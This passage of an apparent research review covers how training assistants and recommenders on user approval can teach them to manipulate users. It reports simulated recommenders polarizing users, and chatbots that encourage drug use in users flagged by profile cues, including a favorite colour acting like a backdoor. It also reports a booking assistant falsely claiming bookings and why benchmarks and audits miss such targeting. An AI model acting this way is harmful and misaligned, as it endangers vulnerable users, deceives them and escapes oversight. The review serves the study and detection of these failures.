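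Training over the long horizon raised engagement by 31 percent. But judged by users' initial preferences, their eventual choices had slightly negative value. The policy had shifted their preferences so that their choices were less random, which made them easier to engage. Training on immediate engagement shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less strongly.

This is a large effect, but Carroll and colleagues chose the setup so that long-horizon training would benefit from manipulation. It is also a weak test of targeting, because the simulated users all began with similar preferences and the long-horizon policy moved those preferences towards the same point.

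*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives the clearest simulated case of targeting. Its recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It observes only six numbers, the counts of recommendations and clicks so far for each source. Five simulated users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, take turns at random, and their clicks all train one policy. The simulation includes a simple form of polarization, in which partisan users who see an article from the opposing side become more likely to click on articles from their own.

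The trained policy first recommended mostly centrist and left-wing articles to left-wing users, whose clicks indicated which kind of user they were. In the second quarter of the session it recommended mainly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. For the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often than they would have at the start. It followed the same pattern for right-wing users, with left and right swapped. It recommended mostly centrist articles to the centrist user, whom no article could polarize.

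The policy learned these opposite tactics for opposite users from pooled clicks, without ever receiving a label for any user. The click history served as user context and kept the two tactics from interfering with each other. The policy also used the same three stages on four simulated users that were not in its training, so it had learned a rule for finding out what works on a user, as well as responses to the five it trained on.

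The polarizing policy gained few extra clicks by one measure. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a crude alternative that picks the first ten articles at random and then sticks with the source that has done best, and the two earned similar rewards. Training still arrived at the polarizing policy each time the researchers repeated it, so a tactic may need only a slight advantage to be learned. But the comparison probably understates the value of polarizing people. About three of the ten random articles come from the side opposed to a partisan user, so the alternative polarizes its users a little by accident and benefits from it.

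### Rewards for users who come back

The risk for real systems depends partly on whether developers reward long-term effects. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) treats the standard training of language models on human feedback as close to *myopic*, meaning that it rewards each response on its own, and describes most deployed recommenders similarly. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) lists shorter horizons as one way to limit a system's influence on its users, though it suggests that penalizing preference shifts may work better.

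Recommender research has since been moving towards longer horizons. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) describes an objective that sums discounted rewards over time, which can include a user returning for another session, upgrading a subscription or uninstalling the app. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes adding a "stickiness" model to an existing model of short-term engagement for Spotify's recommendations. The stickiness model uses user and item features to forecast how strong a listening habit the user will form. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that a method built around users' return visits improved long-term retention in an online experiment with 24 million users.

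Such forecasts can bring long-term effects into training that looks only one session ahead, without the algorithm having to connect one session to another. Suppose half of users return after the careful reply and three quarters return after the reply that builds dependence. A developer adds a bonus to each session's rating, equal to a weight w times the predicted chance of return. The careful reply then scores 0.5 + 0.5w and the other scores 0.4 + 0.75w, so the reply that builds dependence scores higher once w is above 0.4.

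Higher retention doesn't show that a system has manipulated anyone, since people also return to services that are good. The ratings in the two-session example could also describe frank advice that annoys a user at first and proves right a week later. A longer horizon rewards that advice too, while per-session credit discourages it. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) describes a recommender designed for long-term satisfaction, in which a language model filters out categories that a user has seen too often and a second system picks the individual items.

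*MultiSessionCollab* (2026) is the closest of these projects to an assistant with memory. It gives conversational agents a memory of each user's preferences and derives training rewards from how users behave in the interactions. Memory improved collaboration over several sessions, both in experiments and in a study with human users. Here the same arrangement was beneficial, but the training signal would also reward a tactic that made users easier to please, unless the developers measured that separately.

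### What simulated users leave out

In each simulation, the researchers wrote the rule by which recommendations change people. Krueger and colleagues emphasize that they built the shift in interests into the simulation and that their experiments examine how much a training method adds to it. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their polarization rule on studies of social media but simplified it greatly. The simulations can therefore show that a shared policy will exploit a way of changing users if one exists and the training rewards it, but not how easily an assistant changes real people or whether those people would rate it more highly afterwards.

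Smaller effects are harder for training to detect among ordinary variation in ratings. If a user's total over two sessions has a standard deviation of 0.5, a conventional statistical test would need about 100 users per reply to have a good chance of detecting the difference of 0.2 in the example. It would need about 40,000 if the real difference were 0.01. A service with millions of users has enough data to learn a tactic with such a small effect, but a small product might never learn it.

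Simulated users also lack most of what might protect a real person. The users in Carroll and colleagues' experiment have to pick something from every list and can't close the app. Nobody in these simulations talks to friends about what they have read or becomes suspicious of the recommender. Carroll and colleagues expect real preferences to depend on many other beliefs, and predicting them might take far more, and more varied, data than their method needed.

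The recommenders choose among only ten types of article, six kinds of feed or three news sources, few enough for trial and error to find an effective sequence. An assistant chooses among all the texts it could write, so it is much less likely to find a tactic by chance, although a language model starts with considerable knowledge of how people persuade each other.

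## Language models trained on simulated users with profiles

Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users to see whether a language model would still find a tactic that works on one kind of user. Their experiment is the most direct test of the dilution argument. In one setting, they trained one model on pooled ratings from two kinds of user, then measured how it treated each kind.

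### Four settings and a simulated rater

The researchers built four kinds of conversation. In the therapy setting, a user describes a problem such as gambling, drinking or anger and is tempted to give in to it. In the booking setting, the user wants a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or an event ticket, but the assistant's booking tool always returns an error that the user can't see. In the advice setting, the user is considering doing something risky for the first time, such as smoking or skipping a prescribed medicine. In the political setting, the user asks questions that reveal their views.

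Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for these conversations. No training run used the same situation twice, so the chatbot had to learn rules that carried over to new users rather than memorize individual ones.

In most settings, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. The chatbot in the main experiments started as a copy of the same model. For the advice setting, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the rater because Llama's ratings there weren't realistic enough. The rater received a description of what the user wanted and scored each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers told it that a gameable user with a spending problem would like the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend, while other users with the same problem would like to hear that they shouldn't. The researchers therefore created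 the difference in ratings themselves, and the experiment tests whether training on those ratings leads the chatbot to exploit it.

Real users tend to press thumbs-up or thumbs-down only when a reply is unusually good or bad. To imitate this, Williams and colleagues ranked the conversations by rating, treated the top sixteenth as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. Each round usually had 160 conversations per environment, which left ten of each kind. They then trained the model on these examples with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, used the updated model for the next round's conversations, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

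The researchers first made every simulated user gameable. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already had safety training, and at the start it behaved well in almost all conversations, apart from some in the advice setting. Within a few rounds it was behaving badly in all four settings. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use, violence and theft. The booking assistant claimed to have made bookings when it hadn't, or raised doubts about whether the user really wanted to travel. The advice chatbot told a transplant patient that missing one dose of an anti-rejection drug probably wouldn't matter much. The political chatbot agreed strongly with whatever the user seemed to believe.

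None of this is yet targeting, because every user in a setting rewarded the same tactic.

### When 2 percent of users are gameable

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then mixed the two kinds of user. Before each message, the chatbot received a profile that looked like an assistant's stored memory and listed the user's name, age, job, relationship status, history, thought patterns and character traits. Claude gave gameable users traits suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and gave the others traits suggesting independence.

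Williams and colleagues tried several proportions of gameable users, down to 2 percent. At 2 percent, the trained model encouraged harmful behavior in gameable users and gave the other 98 percent appropriate advice. They report that the harm to gameable users hardly changed as their share of the population fell, which is what the earlier formulas predict when a cue cleanly separates the two groups.

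To show that the profile was responsible, the researchers gave the model trained with 2 percent gameable users two versions of the same person. Mateo is a chef who has shouted at his sous chef and snapped at his wife, and who writes that he needs to control his anger. The model praised him for recognizing the harm and suggested exploring its causes when his profile contained independent traits, but it blamed his staff and family and advised him to assert his dominance when the profile contained gullible traits.

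A model trained on simulated users, 10 percent of whom were gameable, strongly advised a user against trying methamphetamine when it had no profile of that user. When the researchers added two lines describing the user as overly dependent on the chatbot and inclined to take its words as absolute truth, the model recommended the drug.

This result is strong evidence against the claim that a small group is safe because it supplies little of the data. It is less informative about how clear the cue has to be, because describing someone as easily persuaded by the chatbot is about as plain a cue as a profile could contain.

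### What the model used to recognize gameable users

Williams and colleagues worried that "gullible" was too close in meaning to "gameable", so they ran four more versions of the therapy setting, each with a different way of telling the two groups apart.

| Version | What distinguished gameable users | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cue, no profile | Fairly clear differences in the first message | The model learned the harmful behavior faster than with profiles |
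| Hard cue, no profile | Subtle differences in the first message | The model struggled with one reply per conversation but had no trouble with two |
| Identical openings | Only what the user wrote after the model's first reply | 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, and 20% of those with others |
| Favorite color | Profiles of gameable users mentioned red things, and the others' mentioned blue things | The model learned the harmful behavior faster than with gullible traits |

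The first three versions had no memory section, so stored memory isn't necessary for targeting. A second turn helps the model target users because their answer to the first reply reveals more about them. In the version with identical openings, that answer was the only evidence about the user, and the model often misjudged them.

Those errors would matter more if gameable users were rare. If 2 percent of users were gameable and the same rates held, out of 1,000 people the model would behave harmfully toward 15 of the 20 gameable users and 196 of the other 980. The low ratings from those 196 would far outweigh the high ratings from the 15, so training would push the model to be more selective or abandon the tactic.

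In all four versions, half the users were gameable. The experiments therefore show that a model can target a rare group with an obvious cue or a common group with a subtle one, but they didn't test a rare group with a subtle cue. Williams and colleagues are accordingly more careful in the conference version of the paper, where they write that such behavior "may be learned" from subtle differences and that the model sometimes had slightly more trouble telling users apart.

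The favorite-color version matters most for assistants with memory because an arbitrary fact in the profile became a trigger for harmful advice. A lucky red armband has nothing to do with being easily led. The model can't have started with a connection between liking red and responding well to bad advice, so it must have learned it from the ratings.

Keeping sensitive traits such as loneliness or gullibility out of stored memory would therefore not help if an innocent detail in the same profile separated the two groups equally well. A person reading the profiles would also have no reason to suspect the color.

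The color cue even worked faster than the description of gullibility. The researchers suggest that a safety-trained model may be more careful with a user described as gullible than with one identified by a favorite color, so it takes longer to find harmful replies that earn high ratings.

In the experiment, however, color divided the two groups perfectly, which real preferences rarely do. Suppose 60 percent of gameable users mention red, compared with 40 percent of everyone else. A mention of red would then raise the chance that a user is gameable from 2 percent to only about 3 percent, far too low for flattery to be worthwhile in the earlier worked example. A real trigger would more likely combine many weak signals, such as a person's job, when they write and how they phrase requests.

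### Personalization that works like a backdoor

Williams and colleagues compare the trained therapy chatbot to a model with a backdoor, except that no attacker chose the trigger. Ordinary training on ratings connected the profile to the behavior.

The researchers conclude that personalization gone wrong can look the same as a backdoor. The favorite-color model supports this well, since someone who examined it without knowing its history could easily think an attacker had planted a backdoor with the color red as its trigger.

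An attacker's trigger, though, can be a phrase that no ordinary user types, so the behavior may not appear until the attacker wants it to. A trigger in a stored profile is active whenever that user writes. This harms the people affected much more often, but it also leaves evidence in the developer's conversation logs that could make the behavior easier to find.

Williams and colleagues suggest that a user could, deliberately or by accident, use feedback to train a model to behave harmfully only towards their own profile, for example through ChatGPT's memory. They didn't test this, and one person's occasional ratings would probably have too little effect on weights shared by millions of users.

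The comparison may also help explain why adding safety data did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as 75 percent of the training data. The researchers took this data from two public datasets of preferred and rejected replies and mixed it into every round. The datasets weren't written around profiles of this kind, so they may have taught the model to behave well in general without changing its behavior when the profile was present.

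Using GPT-4o-mini to remove training conversations it judged harmful worked somewhat better, reducing harm in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model talked users out of booking instead. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from milder ones that passed. If slightly indulgent replies consistently get better ratings than slightly firmer ones, training can lead the model to give far worse replies than any in its training data.

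### Why standard benchmarks missed the targeting

Developers usually check a model with fixed sets of questions before release. Williams and colleagues used three. The first measures whether the model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user hints at an answer. The second measures whether its comments on a poem, argument or math solution change when the user claims to like it or to have written it. The third gives the model unfinished sentences and counts how often at least one of its 25 completions is toxic. Williams and colleagues report these scores, where a higher number is worse:

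| Model | Sycophancy in quiz answers | Sycophancy in comments on work | Toxic completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, 2% of users gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The model that targeted 2 percent of users scored slightly better than the model before training. The one with added safety data scored best but was still harmful in the therapy setting, so a developer who relied on these scores would have chosen it for the wrong reason.

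The benchmarks seem to detect little of the harmful behavior for two separate reasons. Their questions come without a profile, so they never contain the cue that triggers the behavior, and they are also about the wrong subjects. When all users were gameable, the behavior didn't depend on a cue, yet one of the three scores didn't move and the other two rose only modestly. Adding gullible profiles to the quiz questions would therefore fix only the first problem. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) points to the same difficulty on a larger scale, reporting that the models ranked most manipulative on one task don't keep that rank on others.

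### How many conversations an audit needs

An auditor could instead read real conversations. If a fraction g of users are gameable and the auditor draws n conversations at random, one per user, the chance that the sample includes no gameable user at all is

(1 − g)ⁿ

| Share of users who are gameable | Chance that 100 conversations include none | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of including one |
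|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | about 150 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | about 30,000 |

A sample of 100 will usually include someone from a 2 percent group, but it has only about a 5 percent chance of including five or more. An auditor who finds one or two bad conversations in a hundred may well attribute them to random error, because they don't yet suggest a pattern.

These figures are also the best case for the auditor, since they hold only if the model misbehaves in every conversation with a gameable user. People mostly ask assistants about recipes, emails and code. If the tactic works on the subjects of only a tenth of gameable users' conversations, then in the 2 percent case 0.2 percent of all conversations are harmful. A sample of 100 would miss all of them 82 percent of the time, and the auditor would need about 1,500 conversations for a 95 percent chance of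 seeing one.

A language model can read far more conversations than a person, which solves the problem of sample size, but it also makes mistakes. If 20 of 10,000 conversations are harmful, as in the last example, a judge that caught all 20 and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would produce about 120 flags, of which one in six would be correct. Actual detectors are less accurate. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to recognize replies that exploit a customer's disclosed vulnerability. The detectors were right 79 percent of the time when given only the reply, and did worse on kinds of vulnerability they hadn't been trained on.

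The judge also needs to see the profile. In the versions of the therapy setting without gullible traits, GPT-4o-mini often didn't count encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful, but it did when it could see that the user was easily led. A judge that reads only the conversation can't tell when "Treat yourself, you've earned it", which is harmless to most people, would harm a particular user.

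Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting flagged conversations from the same population the model was trained on, and note that only the developer can do this. An outside tester would have to guess which profiles to try, whereas the developer can collect the flagged conversations and look for what those users' profiles have in common. That method could in principle find a trigger as arbitrary as a favorite color, provided the harm was obvious enough for the judge to flag.

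Reading the model's reasoning offers limited help. The researchers gave one trained model a hidden scratchpad and told it to plan its reply there. With gameable users, its notes nearly always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good, even though training had never involved a scratchpad. The notes sometimes mentioned the user's dependence on the chatbot, which would give an auditor a useful lead. But Williams and colleagues warn that such notes may not reflect how the model arrives at its reply.

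### Testing with each user's memory loaded

When Williams and colleagues presented their work on an online forum, a reader asked whether a developer could run its safety tests in the context of gameable users, and repeat them for each user whenever that user's memory had changed by some amount. They replied that such tests could be cheap enough to run periodically on every user's memory, and would probably detect some but not all of the harmful behavior. They guessed that their model would score much worse on the benchmarks if the prompts included the gullible traits, and said they would try it.

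Testing every stored memory has an advantage over sampling because it can catch triggers that affect only a small group, even if the developer doesn't know which traits matter. Any trigger in a user's memory will be in the input when that memory is tested. The favorite-color model would very likely have failed such a test if the questions had included one about gambling or smoking.

The choice of questions becomes the weak point. A single well-chosen question can reveal a lot. In the methamphetamine check, the model gave opposite answers with and without the two lines of traits, but quiz questions might have shown no difference. Each added question also takes more compute, and asking 20 for each of a million users means generating 20 million replies per round of testing. The researchers expect even tests on very long contexts to take little compute compared with the conversations themselves.

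Some targeting would go undetected no matter how many questions the developer asked. In the version with identical openings, the model recognized gameable users from how they answered its first reply, and stored notes don't include that information unless the assistant wrote it down. The judge could also miss tactics like steering someone away from a booking. Williams and colleagues compare memory-loaded testing to running their filter on live conversations. That filter worked fairly well for the blatant harm in the therapy and political settings, but poorly for the subtler behavior in the other two.

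### A follow-up with eleven models

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the four settings and used them to train 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the users in each setting were gameable. The therapy users kept their profiles, but in the other two settings the model had to infer the type of user from the message alone, either from how much the writer seemed to want approval or from how fixed their political opinions were. A second model scored the harm in each reply, and the researchers measured targeting as the difference between the scores for gameable and other users.

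Larger models targeted gameable users less in the therapy setting but more in the advice and political settings. The rank correlation between model size and targeting was −0.84 in the therapy setting (where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), 0.81 in the advice setting, and 0.72 in the political setting.

The therapy and advice settings both involve someone considering a harmful act, so the researchers changed the advice setting step by step to find what caused the reversal. Telling the model it was a therapist alone removed the link between larger size and more targeting. Adding explicit descriptions of vulnerability had a small and unreliable effect. The pattern came close to the one in therapy only after the researchers also gave both groups messages written in the same style. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that larger models respond more cautiously when someone's vulnerability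 is stated openly, but are also better at picking up and exploiting subtle signals of it.

This agrees with what Williams and colleagues found when they replaced gullible traits with favorite colors. In both experiments, a plain description of a user's weakness seems to have made a safety-trained model more careful, and an indirect cue did not. Indirect cues are probably more realistic, because an assistant's memory is more likely to contain ordinary facts than a note that the user is easily manipulated.

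The protection in the therapy setting came from safety training. When Eshuijs and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models without prior safety training, both targeted gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did. The protection could also fail during training. One 4-billion-parameter model showed no targeting for the first half, but its targeting then rose sharply and ended above that of two smaller models from the same family. At the start, its behavior was indistinguishable from that of larger models that remained much safer.

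The existing safety benchmarks that failed to detect targeting in a trained model also mostly failed to predict which models were prone to learning it. Of the seven that the researchers compared, only a sycophancy benchmark was clearly useful. It predicted targeting strongly in the advice setting, less reliably in the political one and not at all in therapy.

The training method also differed, which probably accounts for some of the milder results. Williams and colleagues picked the ten best conversations out of 160, so a single harmful reply with a very high rating could supply a tenth of the round's good examples. Eshuijs and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which generated five replies to each prompt and reinforced those that scored above the others. A harmful reply that the model rarely produces will seldom be among the five.

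GRPO also compares replies to one user's message only with other replies to that same message. Ratings from other users don't enter the comparison, so a tactic that pleases a gameable user is reinforced however much everyone else would dislike it. Feedback from other users can dilute this effect only by changing the weights that all users share.

### How far simulated ratings can be trusted

Neither experiment used ratings from real people. Williams and colleagues say that repeatedly deploying such models to collect ratings would be expensive and, for subjects like drug use, possibly unethical. They point instead to a study with human participants, in which Wen and colleagues found that training on annotators' approval can teach a model to persuade people that wrong answers are right. The stakes in that study were lower, and the model had no profile of the person it was persuading.

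A simulated rater who has instructions to want encouragement will reward it consistently. A real person with a gambling problem might like the encouragement one evening and resent it the next morning, or stop using the chatbot. Li, Narang and colleagues (2026), in *SimAI*, argue that existing simulators of users largely overlook the psychological mechanisms behind people's behavior. Eshuijs and colleagues checked their simulated rater against a second language model and found low agreement, which they attribute to how subjective the task is. (Their measure of harm held up better, agreeing with three human judges about as well as the judges agreed with one another.)

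Williams and colleagues reply that their argument doesn't require typical users to behave this way, only that a small minority give good ratings to harmful responses in some situations. That is easy to believe. But their reply doesn't address the simulated users' unusually clear and consistent ratings, which make the pattern easier to learn.

The models were small by current standards. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behavior also emerged in three of Google's open Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The follow-up used only models from Llama 3's generation or earlier. Its larger models targeted users less in one setting and more in the other two, so nobody can safely extrapolate from these experiments to the much larger models behind commercial assistants.

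The profiles were also simpler than real memories. Claude wrote each one in advance, and the therapy chatbot normally gave a single reply before the conversation ended. The model therefore never wrote notes about a user, influenced what they would contain, or read them in a later session. The experiment tests whether a model can exploit a user's weakness described in the profile, but not whether it would learn to create a weakness.

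In exploratory runs, Williams and colleagues trained language models on conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harmful behavior didn't increase significantly compared with one or two turns. They attribute this to their weak training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective over long horizons. The results from simulated recommenders give that expectation some support, but these runs don't.

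## Training methods that condition on the user by design

Williams and colleagues studied targeting as an unwanted side effect of training on approval. Other researchers deliberately train a shared model on data pooled from many people to give each user the kind of reply they prefer. They have measured how much better the resulting replies suit individuals.

### Why averaging can fail minorities

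*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026), a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that averaged feedback serves a hypothetical average user who may not exist. If 60 percent of annotators prefer direct answers and 40 percent prefer careful caveats, training makes the model direct with everyone. With three independent 60/40 splits, a model that always followed the majority would suit only about 22 percent of users (0.6³) on all three. Gârbacea also cites gains of 15 to 30 percent for personalized models on LaMP, a benchmark with tasks such as tagging movies and writing headlines for a particular user.

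The error from averaging falls mainly on the minority, as Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, prove. Suppose a fraction q of raters belong to the majority and prefer one reply to another with probability a, while the rest prefer it with probability b. A user-blind reward model learns the pooled figure

qa + (1 − q)b

which is wrong by q|a − b| for the minority and by (1 − q)|a − b| for the majority. With a majority of 70 percent, the minority's error is more than twice as large, and it grows as the majority grows.

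Researchers avoid this by giving the model information about the user, which they do in several ways.

| How the user enters | Shared by everyone | Specific to the user | Needed from a new user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned vector | The language model and a generic vector | A vector for each known user | Enough ratings to train a vector |
| Examples from similar users | The language model and a database of past ratings | A few rated replies | Five rated exchanges in the main test |
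| Written profile | The language model | A summary of the user's preferences | Past conversations |
| Trained memory | The language model, which also writes the notes | The notes | Past conversations |

### A learned vector for each user

Li and colleagues add a small set of vectors to an ordinary language model. Known user i has the vector

eᵢ = e₀ + oᵢ

where e₀ is common to everyone and oᵢ is that user's own offset. The system puts eᵢ in front of the prompt, where it acts like a few extra words. A stranger gets only e₀, along with any text they have written about themselves.

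Training adjusts the model and all the vectors together, using a version of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Each training example contains a reply y₊ that user i preferred and a reply y₋ that the user rejected. The loss for that example is

α L(eᵢ) + (1 − α) L(e₀)

with

L(e) = −log σ( β log[ π(y₊ | x, e) / π₀(y₊ | x) ] − β log[ π(y₋ | x, e) / π₀(y₋ | x) ] )

The first term fits the model to the user who made the choice. The second fits the generic vector to the same choice, so new users get roughly the responses that user-blind training would have given them. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms.

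In one test, the researchers replaced the choices of ten annotators of Reddit summaries with fixed rules, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter one. User-blind DPO produced long summaries for everyone. With the vectors, the model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three, even though the training data contained no empty summaries. The model took a mild pattern in the ratings to its extreme, much as Williams and colleagues' chatbot went from slightly indulgent replies to far worse ones.

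A second test used six simulated users with opposing tastes in expertise, detail and style. GPT-4 judged the personalized replies better than those from a DPO model trained without user information in 91 percent of comparisons on average. In 70 percent of comparisons, it also judged them better than replies from a model whose prompt described each user's tastes.

The advantage was smaller on PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 real people from 75 countries who also described themselves and their preferences. The baseline model received those descriptions too, so it wasn't user-blind. The versions with vectors won between 62 and 66 percent of comparisons with it, but the researchers counted a tie as a win for both sides, which puts the break-even point above 50 percent. They used only 76 samples from 20 users. Ten of those users were absent from training, but the main results combine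 both groups. Those ten had no offset of their own, so the experiment can't show that learned vectors help new users.

### Borrowing from similar users

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, look at new users who have rated too little to train a vector. The researchers simulated people by mixing ten existing reward models in different proportions:

Rᵢ(x, y) = Σ_b wᵢ_b · RM_b(x, y)

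Here RM_b is the score from reward model b, and wᵢ_b is the weight that user i gives it. Park and colleagues assumed this structure.

The test had 1,000 new users with five rated exchanges each and a database of 10,000 earlier users with 50 each. The system converted each reply into a list of numbers that captures its meaning, then represented each user by the average difference between the replies they liked and those they rejected. For each new user, it found the 20 most similar earlier users and took from their histories three well-liked replies to questions similar to the new user's. It gave these to Llama-3-8B as examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights.

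Examples borrowed from other users worked slightly better than examples from the new user's own history. The borrowed examples were also closer in subject to the new question, so some of the gain may not come from shared taste. Still, the experiment shows how a database of other people's feedback can inform a reply to someone who has given hardly any.

### Eight methods on three datasets

Whether personalization helps depends heavily on how much users disagree. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways to predict users' choices, including a reward model that ignores who the user is, a separate reward model for each person, and the learned vectors of Li and colleagues. Where users strongly disagreed, the gap between methods reached 36 percent. The largest improvements came on a synthetic dataset whose six users were designed to have opposing preferences.

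On the only dataset with human choices, however, nearly all the methods performed about equally well, because a model given no information about the user already predicted most choices. The dataset contained five annotators' choices between summaries, and each annotator agreed with the majority vote 81 to 87 percent of the time.

Learned vectors were the most accurate method overall, beating separate reward models by up to 6 percent. Other people's data therefore helped even when the system had plenty of the user's own data. But a separate reward model worked better for one simulated user, who agreed with the majority vote only 33 percent of the time. The user-blind model failed to learn this user's preferences, and the vectors captured them only in part. Training shared weights on other people's data can therefore still dilute a user's preferences, even when the model is given the user's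 identity.

Dong and colleagues tested personalization for new simulated users, allowing 30, 100 or 300 pairs of replies per user, each marked with the reply the user preferred. Using the reward model of the most similar known user was barely better than using a model that ignored who the user was. Group Preference Optimization, which trains a model on many users to predict a person's other choices from a few examples, did much better. With 30 to 300 pairs, it came close to a reward model trained on the user's full data of about 100,000 pairs. A 7-billion-parameter model without such training performed close to chance when given three of a user's past choices in its prompt.

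Training on pooled data had thus enabled the method to learn about a new person quickly, but it failed to learn the opposed preferences in the synthetic dataset. Thirty choices is also a lot to ask of an ordinary user. Meta AI's users leave about one heart per thousand messages, so collecting 30 hearts from one person at that rate would take about 30,000 messages.

Dong and colleagues also report that personalization can cause "up to 20% safety misalignment". They measured this with RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two replies higher. They started with a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, and fine-tuned it on individual users' preferences. Its performance on those parts of the test fell by up to 20 percent when the preferences came from the two synthetic datasets, but hardly changed when they came from the human one.

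The researchers tested reward models, not assistants, so this result doesn't mean that 20 percent of an assistant's replies became unsafe. An assistant trained against such a reward model might receive a smaller penalty for unsafe replies, which would be concerning. Part of the fall may come from fine-tuning on data that contained little about safety or reasoning.

### A written profile in the input

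A language model can read a written profile of a user even if it has no vector for them. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) at Meta used this approach in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, drawing on a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. They had a language model summarize each user's conversations into a *persona*, a short description of the user's preferences. They then trained one policy on pairs of replies from all users, again with DPO, with the user's persona included in the input.

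The preference pairs came from two kinds of message. About a quarter of users' messages repeated an earlier request with a complaint, correction or clarification. The model rewrote its reply to address that feedback, and the rewrite counted as the preferred reply. For each of the other requests, the model wrote 64 replies, and a reward model that also received the persona chose the best and the worst.

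To find out what the persona added, the researchers repeated the second method with a reward model that didn't receive it. An OpenAI model judged how well each version's replies suited the user in conversations held out from training. Replies from the version whose reward model received the persona beat ChatGPT's original replies 61.0 percent of the time, compared with 52.7 percent for the version whose reward model didn't.

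However, neither version had the persona in its input during that test, and adding it raised each score by less than two points. Most of the difference must therefore come from cues in the current conversation or from a general style that many users like.

The rewriting method gives clearer evidence that a model can learn to use a profile. Adding the persona raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 1.6 points before training on rewrites and by 7.9 points afterward. Ten human judges also chose the trained models' replies over those of the original Llama-3.1-8B more than 72 percent of the time, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of personas from that of the rest of the training.

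Jin and colleagues then compared two training sets of the same size, one from 1,268 users with a few interactions each and the other from ten users with many. The model trained on more users suited people better, although the dilution argument might suggest the reverse because each person supplied far less of the data. A varied group gives the model more examples of how preferences differ between personas, which it needs to suit someone new.

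### Learning what to remember

In that experiment, a model wrote the personas without any training in what to include. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaMem-v2*, trained a small model called Qwen3-4B both to write notes about a user and to answer from them. The model reads a long conversation history in eight chunks. After each chunk Cₖ it replaces its old memory with a new one,

Mₖ = f(Cₖ, Mₖ₋₁)

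which can hold up to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). The same model f then answers a new question using only the final memory. It receives a reward if the answer fits the user's preferences, and training credits that reward to every earlier memory update.

The credit horizon therefore covers the whole history, which may represent weeks or months of use. But the training couldn't reward changing the user, because GPT-5 had written all of the user's messages in advance and the notes couldn't affect them.

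Jiang and colleagues tested the model on simulated people who were not in its training data. It chose the personalized answer out of four options 55.2 percent of the time and wrote a suitable answer 60.7 percent of the time. GPT-5-Chat, a much larger model that read the conversations without this training, scored 45.6 and 46.2 percent. The researchers had removed questions that a model could answer without the history, so on the multiple-choice test a model with no information about the user should score close to 25 percent, the same as guessing.

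The preferences were mostly implicit. For example, a user might reveal what they like to eat while asking for help with an email. The trained model's notes also included a user's mild pollen allergy and habit of avoiding grassy areas. So training can teach a model to collect personal details before it is clear which questions they will help with.

*Mem-α* (2025) describes an agent that learns to insert, update and delete memories, and is rewarded based on how well a separate system can answer questions from them. *Memory-R1* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach agents to manage memories and select the useful ones before answering. Both methods reward correct answers, whereas an assistant trained on thumbs-up ratings would be rewarded for memories that help it win approval.

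### What people think of replies that use their memories

Most evidence so far comes from simulated users or from models acting as judges. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people supplied memories from their own ChatGPT accounts. They compared pairs of replies to questions they had actually asked, where only one reply drew on their memories. The researchers selected pairs in which using the memories made a substantial difference.

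When the model had instructions to use memories where relevant, participants preferred the reply with memory 38.7 percent of the time and the one without it 41.9 percent of the time. When the instructions encouraged it to bring in personal context whenever possible, the figures were 34.6 and 49.3 percent. Training on preferences like these would discourage an assistant from using memories conspicuously. It might do less to discourage subtler uses, since a model can flatter someone based on their profile without mentioning anything in it.

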